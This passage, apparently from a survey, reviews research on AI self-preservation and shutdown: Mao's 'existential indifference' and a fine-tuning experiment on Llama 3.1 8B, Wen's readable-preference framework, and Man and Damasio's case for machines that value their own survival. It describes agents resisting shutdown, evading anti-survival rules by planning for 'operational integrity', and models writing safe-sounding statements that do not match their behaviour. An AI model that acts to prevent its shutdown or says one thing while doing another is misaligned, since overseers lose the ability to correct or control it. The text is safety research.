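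### Taking away the concern to continue

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, argues that designers should build an AI that places no value on its own continuation, instead of restraining one that does. The model for this is the suicidal state of mind as clinicians describe it, without the suffering. Mao defines the property by comparing two states of the world that differ only in whether the agent is running:

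U(running) − U(off) = G(running) − G(off)

U measures everything the agent values, and G measures how well its final goal is being met. If the equation holds, the agent values running exactly as much as running contributes to that goal.

This changes nothing for the paperclip maximiser, because it never valued survival for its own sake. Mao accepts that an indifferent agent may still resist a shutdown that would harm its goal. The definition is even weaker for a robot with a viability objective. If the robot's final goal is to stay within its limits, and being off counts as outside them, then U and G are the same, the equation holds, and the robot counts as "existentially indifferent" even though it resists shutdown.

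If the final goal is a task, such as delivering parcels, the definition allows the robot to keep its battery charged only as far as the deliveries require. The robot may still regulate its charge as carefully as before, but only as a means of making deliveries, so it should accept being replaced by a better delivery robot.

To stop survival from returning as a means to other goals, Mao proposes a rule that keeps the agent from treating its own existence as something it can plan to protect. Mao notes that a capable agent might get around this by planning for "operational integrity" instead. A broader rule could prohibit planning around anything that varies with whether the agent is running, whatever it is called. But a robot's battery charge varies this way, so a rule strict enough to work would also stop the robot from planning to recharge, which would leave little of its homeostasis.

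Mao also trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 short texts in which an AI accepts its own impermanence. The model's average score for attachment to goals fell from 0.95 in 100 self-descriptions written before the training to 0.71 in 100 written after it. The score also fell, to 0.82, in a comparison model trained on texts about wanting to persist. Mao explains that the scoring method picks up purposeful language in general. Other measures separated the two models more clearly, but all of them concern how a model writes, and a model could learn to write calmly about its end and still act to prevent it. Mao says that the training changed the model's language, but that the results don't show a change in its underlying objective.

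### Preferences in plain language

An active inference agent's preferences are usually a table of numbers. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, proposes writing them as sentences, which a language model would use to judge plans. The system would consist of many agents in layers, with human values at the outermost layer and each layer passing preferences to the one below.

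Wen expects some self-preservation to emerge in such a system without anyone programming it. As a safeguard, agents would have to state any such aim openly, as an extension of the preferences they were given, so that people could inspect it. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It proposes measuring how well agents respond to correction in the middle of a task and observing what obsolete agents do when they are about to be phased out, but it doesn't describe a specific shutdown mechanism.

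Readable preferences would help an engineer notice a sentence such as "being off counts as being out of bounds". Wilson and colleagues trace unexpected behaviour in active inference agents generally to the agent's beliefs, preferences or model, rather than to the way it makes decisions. An engineer who finds the robot blocking the door would therefore know to check those three.

A missing sentence is much harder to notice than a bad one, though, and a designer who forgets the off switch will leave it out in any language. Words can also be too vague to determine whether an agent accepts shutdown. "Being off is acceptable" could mean a preferred probability of 0.01 or 0.9, and in the earlier calculations a robot resisted shutdown at 0.01 and accepted it at 0.9. Wen also warns, when discussing a rival approach, that a model may learn to produce safe-sounding statements that don't reflect what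 it does. The same could happen here if the sentences the agents write don't determine their behaviour.

### Giving machines a stake in their own survival

By contrast, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019) argue in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* that an intelligent agent in a changing and unpredictable world should have the overarching goal of preserving itself, as living things do. They point out that AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they propose building robots that can sense threats to their own existence. Such a robot would then have to develop an equivalent of feelings to guide the behaviour that keeps it going.

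A robot that registers its own overheating as bad could plausibly respond to faults that its designer never listed, and it would need less care from people because it looks after itself. But if it also senses an operator's attempt to switch it off as a threat, the same general ability will help it find ways to stop the operator. The better it gets at finding new ways to survive unforeseen dangers, the harder it will be to predict how it might resist.

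The robot may not need a stake in its continued existence to get most of the benefit of regulating itself. Overheating, damage and an empty battery all harm it while it is supposed to be running. A robot built to stay within its limits until it receives a shutdown signal has a reason to avoid each of them and no reason to delay the signal. Animals can't be switched off and on again, so they have never had a reason to separate staying within their limits from continuing to exist. Man and Damasio might reply that a robot with no stake in whether it continues doesn't really have goals of its own. If they are right, designers who want machines with goals of their own will have to accept some resistance to shutdown.
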